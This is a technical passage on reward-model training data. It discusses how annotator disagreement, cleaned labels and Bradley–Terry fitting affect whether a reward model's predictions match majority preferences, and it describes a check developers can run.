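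Some disagreement also harms training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Verified labels that followed clear guidelines improved results on all its benchmarks. This is a good argument for cleaning labels about mathematics or code, where one answer is usually correct. On matters of taste, labels may be consistent only because the guidelines favoured one preference, and a model trained on them would score better on a benchmark whose labels favoured the same preference.

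Averages can stay stable even when annotators disagree a lot. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers ranked the six language models in MultiPref in the same order, despite the differences between the two groups. But the models' win rates changed enough between groups that Jha estimates switching groups would change at least one model's place in a list of ten 86% of the time. Stable averages also provide little assurance about a reward model, because it learns from individual labels.

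The most common defence of a single score is probably that cycles are rare, and this may well be true. Kaufmann and colleagues say only that cycles are "quite possible". But even without cycles, Bradley–Terry can score the short answer below the medium one. The absence of cycles guarantees that some reward model agrees with every majority, but not that fitting Bradley–Terry will produce that model.

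A developer can check for this by having several people label every pair among three or more answers to the same question, then comparing the majorities with the fitted probabilities. In the example, the check would show that 60% of labellers prefer a to b, while the model predicts 42%. Most datasets do not allow this check, because they contain one label per pair and often only two answers per question. When a question has two answers and each has a separately fitted score, Bradley–Terry always gives the majority's choice the higher probability. But a reward model calculates its scores from features such as length, so labels on one question affect the scores of answers to another, and its predictions can still conflict with the majority.
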